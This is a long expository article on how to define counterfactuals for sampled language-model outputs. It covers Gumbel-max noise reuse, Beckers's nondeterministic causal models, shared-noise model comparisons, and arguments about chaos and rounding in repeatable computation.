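Both groups independently chose the Gumbel-max rule. The computer draws a separate noise value for every token, adds it to the natural logarithm of that token's probability, and selects the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest value in a sample. A program can generate it as −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. About nine in ten values lie between −1.1 and 3.0. This noise ensures that the computer selects each token with exactly that token's probability.

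Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The table shows what happens when the probabilities change and the noise stays the same.

| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.511 + 0.2 = −0.311 | −0.916 + 0.5 = −0.416 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.357 + 0.2 = −0.157 | −1.204 + 0.5 = −0.704 | A |
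| 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.204 + 0.2 = −1.004 | −0.357 + 0.5 = 0.143 | B |

If the model chose A when its probability was 0.6, it must also choose A at 0.7 with the same noise, whatever that noise was. This is an example of counterfactual stability: another token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor. When A goes from 0.6 to 0.7, its probability is multiplied by 1.17 and B's by 0.75, so B cannot replace it. When A falls to 0.3, its probability is multiplied by 0.5 and B's by 1.75, so B can replace it but does not have to. If the noise for A had been 2 instead of 0.2, A would still have won, by 0.796 to 0.143. Half of all the noise values that produce A when its probability is 0.6 also produce A when it is 0.3, whereas a fresh run at 0.3 would produce A only 30% of the time.

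The method of laying probabilities end to end on a line does not have this property. Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.5 and "purple" and "green" have 0.25 each. A draw of 0.70 falls in the section for "purple", which runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If "blue" drops to 0.2 and the other two rise to 0.4 each, "purple" runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the same draw gives "green". The probabilities of "purple" and "green" rose equally, but the answer switched because of their order on the line. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the answer would have stayed "purple".

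Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for the rule from a model of human choice. Psychologists and economists have long modelled a choice between options by giving each option a fixed value plus independent noise, and assuming that the person takes the option with the highest total. If there are more than two options and the choices must follow the softmax probabilities, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. But Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of this model as an appeal to precedent, and other stable rules would give different counterfactuals. Beckers objects to treating a model as deterministic in this way, partly because stability suits some purposes better than others.

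*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, implements the Gumbel-max rule. When a text was sampled this way, the recorded noise can be used to work out what the program would have produced, but applying the rule to text sampled by another method means assuming a process that did not generate it.

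### Questions that do not depend on the rule

In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) gives the sampler one random number between 0 and 1 for each token and treats these numbers, along with the prompt, as causes outside the model. The text is then a deterministic function of the prompt and the random numbers. A question only about probabilities has the same answer under any sampling rule that reproduces them.

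Simmons uses this view to define when a language model simulates something else, such as a fair coin, for an observer. The observer thinks of the coin as deterministic too. Before the toss, it is in a state that will lead to heads or one that will lead to tails, with equal probability. The observer also has a few prompts, such as "flip a coin", and a way of interpreting the outputs, such as reading "Heads" as heads. Under this definition, called causal abstractive simulation, the language model simulates the coin for the observer if the observer's model of the coin is a correct simplified description of the language model's causes and effects. This requires the interpreted outputs to have the same probabilities as the coin.

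A language model that gives "Heads" a probability of 51% almost passes if it samples from its two most likely tokens. It fails with greedy decoding, because it then always answers "Heads". A model that answers "H" or "T" with equal probability fails if the observer recognises only the full words, but would pass if the observer also accepted the letters. The example shows that moving the randomness outside the model is a convenient description. But Simmons assumes that the observer never intervenes on the coin, so the example tests only whether the probabilities match and does not help to choose between rules for counterfactuals.

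### Changing a word in a finished text

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. In one example, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who searches for a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original draws, the model repeated the next sentence and part of the one after before diverging. In that version, Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

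The noise was the same, so the change of name must have altered the probabilities enough to change the ending. The effects of other edits were hard to guess from their size. Deleting the word "trusty" from the ship's description changed only the last few words of the story, but renaming the ship brought in a rival captain who defeated Lyra.

A larger test used 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers replaced one token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated the rest. They then measured the edit distance between the new and original texts, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. For both models, continuations were closer to the original text when they reused the original noise than when they used new noise. The same was true with top-p and top-k sampling,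 which can break the guarantee of stability. Reusing the draws also kept the texts closer when the researchers used the line method on Llama, but the effect was smaller than with Gumbel-max.

They also used the method to look for demographic bias. Each model generated records of fictional people, listing details such as age, sex, race, occupation, income and education in a fixed order. After discarding people with no income, the researchers had 114 records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the later details with the original noise.

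In Llama's records, men and women had the same median income. But when Chatzi and colleagues changed men to women, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. This happened whether they held occupation and the other intervening details fixed or let the model regenerate them, though regenerating them gave more varied results. They describe the effect as moderate. Ministral gave Asian American people less education when the researchers changed their race to any other, and changing it to Black also shifted their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities.

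The choice of sampling rule affects the finding about most individuals, which comes from comparing each person with one particular alternative version. Another rule could have paired people with different versions. The rule doesn't affect the average change in income, because with enough fictional people, fresh draws would show the same average under any rule.

### Recovering draws that nobody recorded

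Usually nobody has saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues developed hindsight Gumbel sampling, a way to reconstruct noise that could have produced an existing text. At each position, they run the network to get the scores, then draw a winning total for the token that actually appeared. They draw totals for the other tokens only from values below the winning one. Then they subtract each token's score from its total to get its noise.

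In the example with A and B, suppose the text contains A, which had a probability of 0.6. The program draws a winning total of 0.9 for A and a lower total of 0.1 for B. Subtracting the logarithms of their probabilities gives noise of 1.411 for A and 1.016 for B. If the probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7, the totals become 0.207 and 0.659, so B wins. But the program could also have drawn a total of 2 for A, and then A would have won again.

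The text only narrows down what the noise could have been, as with the unrecorded draw in the three-colour example. An engineer can repeat the reconstruction to estimate how often each continuation would have occurred. The model is still deterministic in theory, but without a record of the draws, the engineer can only give probabilities for what it would have written.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply the reconstruction to human writing. They take a student's essay, find noise that would have led a language model to write it, and then ask the model for a version that scores better on one criterion. They multiply the recovered noise by a setting called β, and a higher β keeps the new essay closer to the original. On essays by university students learning English, the new versions were closer to both the originals and the intended scores than those from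 three other methods. On summaries by schoolchildren, one of those methods stayed closer to the originals but rarely achieved the intended score. The method is useful for teaching, but it does not show what the student would have written, because the student's choices did not come from the model's probabilities.

### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues developed their method to study changes to the model itself. Researchers can edit a fact by altering some of the weights, or steer a model by shifting its internal representations as it runs. Ideally, such a change would affect only its target. When the noise is held fixed, any difference in wording means that the change altered the model's probabilities.

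The researchers tested this on OpenAI's early model GPT-2 XL and on Llama 3 8B. One edit made a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another made it place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Other changes steered the models towards honesty or from male to female biographies, or replaced Llama with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. Each original model continued 500 openings from Wikipedia, most of them unrelated to the edits, and the researchers then generated counterfactual versions of the continuations.

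The two factual edits were the most precise, but they still changed the texts by about 10–15% in edit distance. The unedited GPT-2 XL had placed a species of moth in Mexico and Central America, but after the edit about koalas it placed the moth in Switzerland and northern Italy. The other changes had larger effects. These distances show that the edits affected unrelated subjects, but they do not measure how much the probabilities moved, because one different token can change everything after it.

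The edits also did not always make the intended change. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. When the location changed, other details often changed too. One original sentence had the museum founded in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre, and the counterfactual version had it founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

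The 45.4% figure probably understates how well the edit worked. The recovered noise makes the original tokens more likely to reappear, so "Paris" can remain in a counterfactual even where a fresh run of the edited model would be more likely to write "Rome". Three of the 13 prompts also already mentioned Paris.

### Comparing models with the same luck

Corvelo Benz and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original causal model, use shared noise to compare different models. Two copies of the same model may score differently on a test by luck if their random draws are separate, but they give identical answers if they use the same noise. Here the same seed is enough, because both models start from the same prompt and their draws match from the first token. The models must have the same vocabulary.

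On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, using the same noise for two models does not change the expected difference between their scores, but it can make the estimate of that difference more precise. The variance of the estimate with separate noise equals its variance with shared noise plus twice the covariance of the two scores under shared noise. Shared noise therefore helps if the models tend to be right or wrong together.

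Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model is right 60% of the time and the other 70%. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. With shared noise and a stable rule, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so their scores differ in 10% of runs. The variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the comparison needs a fifth as many samples for the same precision.

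The reduction in samples was smaller in real tests, but still large. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in college computer science. With shared noise, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference between the models' scores to within about 3.4 percentage points. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was essentially none for very different models, because their scores were hardly correlated.

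Sharing the noise can change the result when a judge picks the better of two answers. The researchers had six versions of Llama answer 500 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, the 8-billion-weight model and a version compressed to 8 bits won 38.6% and 38.3% of their comparisons, too close to tell which was better. With shared noise, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model was clearly ahead. Both won less often with shared noise because it produced more ties, 24% more between these two models.

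Corvelo Benz and colleagues also construct an example in which the order of three models changes even with unlimited samples. The example uses two prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one.

| Model | Chance of preferred answer, first prompt | Chance of preferred answer, second prompt | Average win rate, separate noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
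| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first with separate noise and second with shared noise, while model 1 moves from last to first. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that an apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from randomness in the answers. In this example, though, the difference also comes from how ties are counted. If each tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last, which is also the order of the models' average chances of giving the preferred answer.

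### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing the noise for each token favours the same token when it should preserve the meaning of the action. In an agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions, the same token can stand for different actions in different situations. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. They then consider what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The recovered noise makes "2" more likely again, so an agent that acted cautiously appears reckless in the counterfactual.

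Their alternative adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. The method has three steps:

1. From the observed meaning, it infers the noise that affects meaning.
2. It applies that noise to the new situation to find how likely each meaning would be there.
3. It adjusts the probabilities of the available actions to match.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the three options in the jungle, and only options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step assigns caution a probability of 0.9, options 1 and 3 rise to 0.45 each and option 2 falls to 0.1. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works for models whose internal scores are not public.

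Pona and colleagues compared the two approaches on short biographies and Reddit comments. They steered the model from male to female subjects for the biographies and changed the last token of the prompt for the comments. The table shows how often the most likely meaning in the counterfactual differed from the original. The researchers either chose the categories themselves (professions and emotions) or had a language model find them.

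| Test and model | Chosen categories: abstract method | Chosen categories: token method | Discovered categories: abstract method | Discovered categories: token method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% | 12% | 38% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% | 27% | 54% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% | 41% | 67% |

The abstract method has an advantage in this test because it uses the original meaning to generate the counterfactual, and the test checks whether that meaning survived. A low rate of change can also be undesirable. If steering a model towards female biographies makes it write about nurses instead of surgeons, a researcher looking for bias needs to see that change, and a method that holds the profession steady would hide it. The abstract method also requires many samples and a sensible choice of categories, since too few categories would hide important differences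 and too many would make the results hard to interpret.

Agents pose another problem, because their actions change what they see next. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the causal model of Chatzi and colleagues to an agent that acts in an environment and then reports to its user. It uses Gumbel-max for the agent's tokens and a separate function for the environment's response to study what the report would have been if the user had made a different request. A record of the model's draws is not enough to determine this. If the new request leads the agent to query another database or call another service, the engineer also needs to know how that system would have responded.

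## The view that a model is a nondeterministic causal process

Suppose a chatbot is asked for its favourite colour and answers "blue", and we want to know what it would have said if asked for its favourite food instead. Sander Beckers of University College London argues that we can simply ask the second question now. One new run shows something the model might have said, and many new runs show how likely each answer was. Chatzi and colleagues, and Ravfogel and colleagues, think that this is not enough when the model samples its tokens, because the new run uses new random draws, but Beckers argues that the original draws are not needed. He published the argument in July 2026 in the proceedings of KR, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning.

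### Two readings of the same program

The argument depends on what a language model is. On the literal reading, it is the program that runs on the computer, including the pseudo-random number generator and whatever supplies the seed. Every step of that program is deterministic, so the right description is a structural causal model in which the text so far and the generator's number together determine the next token.

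On the idealised reading, a language model is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token after any text, and each token is drawn truly at random according to those probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it involves no random draw and the two readings agree.

Beckers thinks that the recorded-noise approach fits neither reading. Like the literal reading, it includes the sampler's workings in the causal model. But its defenders replace the sampler with one that follows the Gumbel-max rule, which they chose because it keeps counterfactual texts close to the originals, and they treat the result as the same language model. On the literal reading, replacing the sampler makes a new program. The idealised reading leaves the sampler out of the model, so the sampler's workings cannot determine what the model would have written.

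This criticism is weaker when the software already uses the Gumbel-max rule, as PyTorch's default sampler does. Storing the random number generator's state then changes nothing about how the system generates text, and is close to the literal reading.

### A causal model without noise

A nondeterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows that show which variables directly cause which (without loops), and the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. It leaves these probabilities as they are, whereas a structural causal model would add noise variables until every value was fully explained.

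*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) gives the example of a patient who receives no treatment and does not recover. A deterministic model has to contain a fact about whether this patient would have recovered with treatment, even if nobody can discover it. A nondeterministic model can treat both outcomes as possible.

Under the rule for counterfactuals, a variable keeps its actual value if all of its direct causes keep theirs. If any of them changes, the variable gets its ordinary probabilities for the new values. What happened on one occasion therefore shows nothing about what would have happened if the causes had taken other values. Not everyone who accepts nondeterministic causes accepts this rule. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) proposes a different definition of a counterfactual and argues that only this definition preserves the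 predictive power of causal statements.

In a language model, the direct causes of each token are all the tokens before it, including the prompt. Suppose that the prompt x produced the answer y, and someone asks about a different prompt, x*. Beckers proves that

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The left side is the probability that the answer would have been y* if the prompt had been x*, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability that the model answers x* with y*, which doesn't depend on the actual answer, y.

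The proof relies on the prompt being one of the direct causes of every token in the answer. Changing even one word of the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token, so the first part of the rule never applies. Every token gets its ordinary probabilities, and multiplying these together gives the ordinary probability of the whole answer.

The result would not hold for a simpler program that used only the previous word. Suppose it had continued "the red cat" with "sat". If the prompt had been "the black cat", the previous word would still have been "cat", so under the rule the program would certainly have written "sat" again. Beckers notes that the result does not hold for Markov decision processes, a common model of step-by-step decisions, because their next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

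The same reasoning applies when someone changes a word in the middle of an answer. The earlier tokens stay as they were, and each later token has its ordinary probability given the edited text. Chatzi and colleagues changed Captain Lyra's name and let the model continue with new draws. On this view the result was a counterfactual, though they regarded it as only an intervention. The reasoning also applies to temperature, if the causal model includes it as a cause of every token. In the earlier three-colour example, the chance that the model would have written "blue" at the lower temperature is then the same as in a fresh run, even though it wrote "purple".

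The theorem does not cover changes to the network's weights or internal representations, such as the edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome. Beckers leaves such changes to future work.

It also assumes that the causal model includes every cause of the answer. A service might secretly give half its users a version that always refuses a certain request and the other half a version that never does. An outsider who pooled all the answers would see a 50% refusal rate, and would tell a user who had been refused that rewording the request had an even chance of working. Rewording would never work for that user, because the refusal shows that they have the version that always refuses.

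### What the probabilities leave open

Suppose a model screens job applications and answers with a single token. X is 1 if the CV carries the applicant's own name and 0 if it carries a certain other name. Y is 1 if the model rejects the application and 0 if it accepts it. Repeated tests show that P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.3 and P(Y = 1 given X = 0) = 0.5. The model rejected one applicant who applied under their own name. Would it have accepted them under the other name?

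A deterministic model needs noise that determines what happens under both names. This allows only four possibilities, and the table shows three ways of assigning probabilities to them.

| What the noise makes the model do | First choice | Second choice | Independent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only the applicant's own name | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Reject only the other name | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
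| Reject both | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Accept both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Probability of acceptance under the other name, given the actual rejection | 100% | 0% | 50% |

All three choices give rejection rates of 30% and 50%, so no number of ordinary test runs can distinguish them. The rejection rules out the second and fourth rows. This leaves only the first row under the first choice, so the other name would certainly have helped, and only the third row under the second choice, so it could not have helped. Other choices give every probability in between. The data therefore do not determine the probability of the counterfactual.

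The nondeterministic reading gives 50%, the model's ordinary acceptance rate for the other name. This matches the last column, where the noise for one name is independent of the noise for the other. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers proves that there is always exactly one model of this standard deterministic kind that gives the same counterfactual probabilities as the nondeterministic reading. Beckers prefers this choice because any other assumes a link between what happened and what would have happened under different causes, and a complete list of real causes gives no basis for such a link.

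### The day of the week

Beckers argues against looking inside the program to find the noise it really used, because the answer would then depend on details that nobody asking the question cares about. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock, and someone who ran it on a Tuesday asks which output would have been most likely for a different prompt. If the answer were based on the actual noise, it could change entirely when they added "and if it had been Wednesday". It could also depend on the processor time or the state of the generator. An explanation that depended on such details would apply only to that exact installation of the software.

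Computer scientists already ignore these details when they interpret probabilistic programs, which are programs with instructions to draw at random. The standard approach, which Beckers traces to a 1981 paper by Dexter Kozen, treats the probability distribution as a basic part of the program's meaning, whatever method the computer uses to sample from it. Replacing one good random number generator with another doesn't change what such a program means. Beckers wants to treat language models the same way.

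The argument works best against the fully literal reading. Defenders of recorded noise can hold the random draws fixed without including the clock, and then the day of the week makes no difference.

### What keeping the draws fixed adds

Their main reply is that the draws are actual numbers inside the machine, which an engineer can store and reuse. In the CV example, both the Gumbel-max rule and the method of laying probabilities along a line amount to the second choice in the table. The other name raises the risk of rejection, so a draw that led to rejection under the applicant's own name would also have led to rejection under the other name. The nondeterministic reading gives the applicant a 50% chance of acceptance under a name that makes rejection more likely. That figure is correct as a forecast for a new run, but the apparent benefit comes entirely from drawing again.

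Beckers contrasts the two approaches using a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with each number equally likely whatever the prompt. The model picks 1. On the nondeterministic reading, there is a 99.9% chance that it would have picked another number if the prompt had been different, even though the prompt has no effect on the probabilities. Under a stable rule, it would certainly still have picked 1. The second answer is more useful to anyone who wants to know what difference the prompt made.

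Beckers accepts that closeness to the original answer is sometimes useful, but regards it as a bias that researchers add for a purpose. They can add it without recorded draws by taking the ordinary probabilities for the new prompt, removing the answers that a stable rule would forbid, and rescaling the rest. For the CV, this removes acceptance and leaves only rejection, as the recorded draw does.

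The two methods sometimes give different probabilities. In another of Beckers's examples, a model gives three answers probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and produces the second. With a different prompt, the probabilities would be 40%, 0% and 60%. Stability rules out neither the first answer nor the third, so the direct method leaves them at 40% and 60%, while the Gumbel-max rule gives 35% and 65%. Beckers objects that neither the observation nor the idea of stability justifies this shift. The objection succeeds if the rule is only a way of expressing closeness, but if the program actually sampled by the Gumbel-max rule, the shift correctly describes what it would have done.

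### Which questions each reading answers

Explanations often describe a small change to the input that would have led to a very different output. A rejected applicant might learn that one more year of experience would probably have changed the result. For a model that samples, the search is for a small change that makes a different answer likely. Reusing the original random draws favours the original answer, so such changes are harder to find. The nondeterministic view suits this task better, and it also works for commercial models whose samplers are secret.

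Beckers also suggests using the nondeterministic reading to check a model's explanations of itself. A researcher would ask the model how it would have answered a different question, then ask that question many times and compare the answers with what the model predicted. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tried a version of this in 2025 and found that models did rather poorly, but their method is sound only for models that do not sample. His reading would extend the method to models that do.

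Comparing two models takes fewer test runs when they share draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sharing draws changes only which of the models' answers are paired, not each model's own probabilities. A researcher can therefore use shared draws without accepting any view about what the models would have written. Recorded draws are also the right tool for replaying an incident on the system where it happened.

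Assigning blame for a single output is harder. One common measure is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that a harmful outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that in a nondeterministic causal model with no hidden causes, this equals the ordinary probability of avoiding the outcome when the cause is absent. Suppose a language model gives dangerous advice 3% of the time when a certain sentence is in the prompt and 1% of the time without it. If it gives dangerous advice in response to a prompt with the sentence, the probability of necessity is 99%. Deterministic causal models allow any value from 67% to 100%, and a stable rule gives 67%.

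The nondeterministic answer would still be 99% if the sentence had no effect and the rate was 1% either way, so the figure is weak grounds for blaming the sentence. A stable rule would give zero in that case. The nondeterministic measure is always high for rare outcomes, because a fresh draw would almost always have avoided the harm. Watson and Beckers notice a similar problem in medicine, where the measured probability of harm includes harm from pure chance. They suggest that doctors could use the figure for an ineffective treatment as a baseline. The same comparison would help with language models, and so would reporting the two rates, 3% and 1%, next to any verdict about one answer.

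Another approach to blame, besides the probability of necessity, is to ask whether one event actually caused another. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) develops an account of what this means, but leaves extending it to models with probabilities for later.

### Facts or descriptions

The dispute continues an older one between the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one, and he uses the deterministic model to define counterfactuals. Dawid objects that these variables may not correspond to anything real, in which case counterfactuals based on them are meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid that the variables may not be real, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still be meaningful.

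To show that such cases exist, Beckers describes a deterministic system in terms too coarse to predict it. For example, a wheel with three positions might make a lamp red, green or blue. A causal model that records only whether the wheel is in the first position cannot predict whether the lamp will be green or blue when the wheel is in another position. A variable that distinguished the second position from the third would break Beckers's requirement that every variable can be set independently of the others. It would need a value even when the wheel is in the first position, and there would be no fact for that value to describe. A deterministic mechanism can therefore have an accurate description that is irreducibly probabilistic.

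In a language model on a computer, by contrast, the number that the generator returns is real, and an engineer can set it to any value while keeping the prompt the same. By Beckers's own standard, a deterministic model that includes the actual draws and sampling rule is realistic, and leaving them out omits a cause of the token. The case for reading language models as nondeterministic therefore rests on what people mean when they talk about a model. Beckers acknowledges this, calling the generator an implementation detail that people usually ignore, much as a pool player can ignore the exact physics of the balls.

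Most of the disagreement is thus about which description to use. Watson and Beckers prove that when a cause and an effect each have two possible values, unrestricted deterministic and nondeterministic models allow exactly the same combinations of actual and counterfactual outcomes. The two kinds of model can differ under further assumptions. For example, a deterministic model cannot satisfy the assumption that no hidden state ever makes an outcome certain.

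Some of the questions are still factual, such as whether a service stored its draws and which sampling rule it used. The answers determine what that installation would have produced. An engineer could even build a sampler that behaves as the nondeterministic reading describes, by computing each token's seed from a secret number and all the text so far. Any change to the prompt would then produce practically unrelated draws, and reusing the secret number would give the same counterfactual probabilities as running the model afresh. On a machine that instead reuses its draws position by position, keeping the draws and running the model afresh can give different answers about the same rejected applicant, so anyone who reports such an answer has to say whether the draws stayed fixed.

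## The view that some unpredictability can never be removed

Some researchers argue that part of what language models do will always be unpredictable, even though an engineer can replay a model's answer exactly by fixing the order of addition and recording the random draws. They attribute this to rounding errors in the running model, to the training process, or to the gap in intelligence between the system and the people watching it. These arguments need separate tests because, for example, a limit on predicting the result of training may not affect someone who already has the finished network.

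### Rounding noise as a source of novelty

Karelin and colleagues, who study lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, argue that rounding errors vary from run to run because large parallel computers add numbers in an arbitrary order. The chaotic dynamics of a deep network then amplify these differences until the text changes. They conclude that nobody can repeat a run of a large model in every detail, and they doubt that engineers can keep thousands of devices perfectly synchronised.

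Karelin and colleagues call such unrepeatable runs "mortal", a word the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had used for programs so closely tied to one piece of hardware that nobody can copy them to another. An ordinary program is "immortal" because anyone can restart it from the same state. Karelin and colleagues hold that things have meaning for living beings partly because living beings can be lost for good. They argue that if the starting conditions settle everything a system does, meaning cannot influence its behaviour. They suggest that unrepeatable runs could be a basis for genuinely new behaviour, and that some of the surprising abilities of language models may come from such runs.

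Thinking Machines got identical answers from a very large model, which contradicts the claim about repeatability. The devices don't have to be synchronised, and each core can finish at any time, as long as the software adds the results in a fixed order. Karelin and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic algorithms exist but object that they are usually slower. The fastest one is now only a little slower.

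The claim about novelty is harder to test, but Karelin and colleagues offer a criterion. They write that randomness has no constructive role if removing it does not affect the system's behaviour. Rounding noise has little constructive role by this standard, since in the tests by Xin and colleagues it often changed the wording of mathematics answers but rarely the final result. The criterion also oddly implies that a model would gain or lose its lifelike status whenever an engineer switched the deterministic mode off or on, although its weights and skills stayed the same.

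Other kinds of randomness are useful. Sampling varies a model's answers, and random choices during training help a network find good solutions. But a pseudo-random number generator with a known seed can supply both kinds, so this randomness can be repeatable.

### Chaos in a repeatable system

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* points out that chaos does not make a system random. In a chaotic system, a small difference d between two starting states grows on average to about d × exp(λn) after n steps. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos.

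Suppose λ is 0.3 and two runs first differ by one part in 10¹⁵. The difference reaches 1% after about 100 steps. If the first difference were a thousand times smaller, that would take only 23 steps longer. Any realistic improvement in measurement therefore extends a forecast only a little, though two runs that start exactly the same never diverge.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, demonstrated this with released language models. At each step, Jones averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and fed that average back as the next input after a fixed prompt, instead of having the model choose a token as usual. Jones varied the temperature and steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal state.

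At some settings the model fell into a loop. In one case its most probable tokens spelled out "The existence", paragraph after paragraph. With slightly stronger steering, it alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence", and the Lyapunov exponent was positive, a sign of chaos. Chaos appeared in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

Jones then ran 448 cases twice on the smallest model, using 64-bit numbers. When the matrix sizes were the same in both runs, all 448 pairs matched to the last bit, including 192 that Jones had classified as chaotic. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped the cases into batches, 190 of the 192 chaotic runs drifted apart, but 182 of the 192 repeating ones stayed together. The chaotic runs separated close to the step their Lyapunov exponents implied. Chaos therefore explains why a rounding difference can grow so large, but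 the difference must first come from another source, such as a change in batching.

The experiment used an unusual form of feedback, unlike ordinary text generation. Jones also tested three reasoning models that sampled their working text normally, using the same random draws each time. Changing the batches altered between 10.2% and 21.5% of their answers to school mathematics problems. All 132 changes occurred on problems where the model hit a limit on the length of its working or its answer in at least one run. No answer changed on the 477 problems where it finished both times. The limits were short, but 17.2% of answers still changed in a later test of one model with a longer limit, so the rate for reasoning that has room to finish remains uncertain.

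Jones found no sign that chaos made ordinary answers better or worse. Slight steering moved the feedback loop into or out of chaos for 508 of 1,000 multiplication prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher in the chaotic setting, with a margin of error of ±0.72 points. This result does not support the proposal of Karelin and colleagues, but the evidence is indirect because the chaos was in the feedback loop rather than in the sampled answers.

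Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for the same sensitivity inside a single forward pass. They made tiny changes to the vectors that represent a prompt in Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, then measured how much the final vector changed. Rounding erased the smallest changes. Rounding errors in the early layers amplified somewhat larger ones unpredictably. The largest changes had effects that reflected the real difference in the input.

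Most tiny steps had no effect, so the median instability was zero. The mean was in the hundreds of thousands or millions, because a few steps caused a small jump and the researchers divided each jump by the minute size of the step. Such jumps matter when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the model's two leading tokens had nearly equal scores, then mapped which token scored higher under further changes of up to one part in a hundred million. On one map, the higher-scoring token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time, and the areas where each token led formed 861 separate regions.

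Each point on that map is a slightly different input, so the map shows sensitivity to the input rather than randomness. The researchers also had to create the tie, since the leading token is normally well ahead on this prompt. They also conclude that rounding prevents distributed systems from guaranteeing repeatable results, and that it explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems where several models work together. The repeatable servers contradict the first conclusion, and the experiments did not test the second because they included no multi-model systems.

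### Which network training produces

Ly and Gong argue that better arithmetic would not remove one limit on predicting the outcome of training. Training starts from a set of weights, usually random, and adjusts them step by step until the network performs well. Different starting weights can lead to different final states. All the starting weights that lead to the same final state make up that state's basin of attraction, much as a river basin is all the land from which rain drains into one river.

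If the border between two basins is smooth, only starting points close to the border are hard to predict. Someone who knows the starting points more precisely can classify more of them correctly. In a riddled basin, any region around a starting point, however small, contains a nonzero share of points that lead somewhere else.

Ly and Gong measure this with an uncertainty exponent, φ. They start two training runs a distance ε apart and estimate the probability, f(ε), that they end in different states. For small distances,

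f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

With a smooth border, φ is 1, so halving the distance halves the probability. With φ = 0.5, the distance must shrink to a quarter to halve the probability. If φ is 0, greater precision does not reduce the probability.

Ly and Gong first studied a network with only four weights and two hidden neurons, which learned to fit eight data points. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical adjustments, so they remain identical for the rest of training. Ly and Gong found that at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment), training could settle into this state while the weights kept changing chaotically.

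On average, this chaotic state attracts networks whose neurons are nearly identical, but in places it repels them. It repelled them in 28.9% of 32-step stretches of training and in 0.7% of 512-step stretches. A repelled network may instead end up with neurons that mirror each other, or with weights that grow without limit. The chaotic motion spreads the places where this happens throughout the basin, so starting points with different outcomes are mixed together at every scale.

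The exponent for this small network was 0.080, so halving the chance of a different outcome would require specifying the starting weights almost 6,000 times more precisely.

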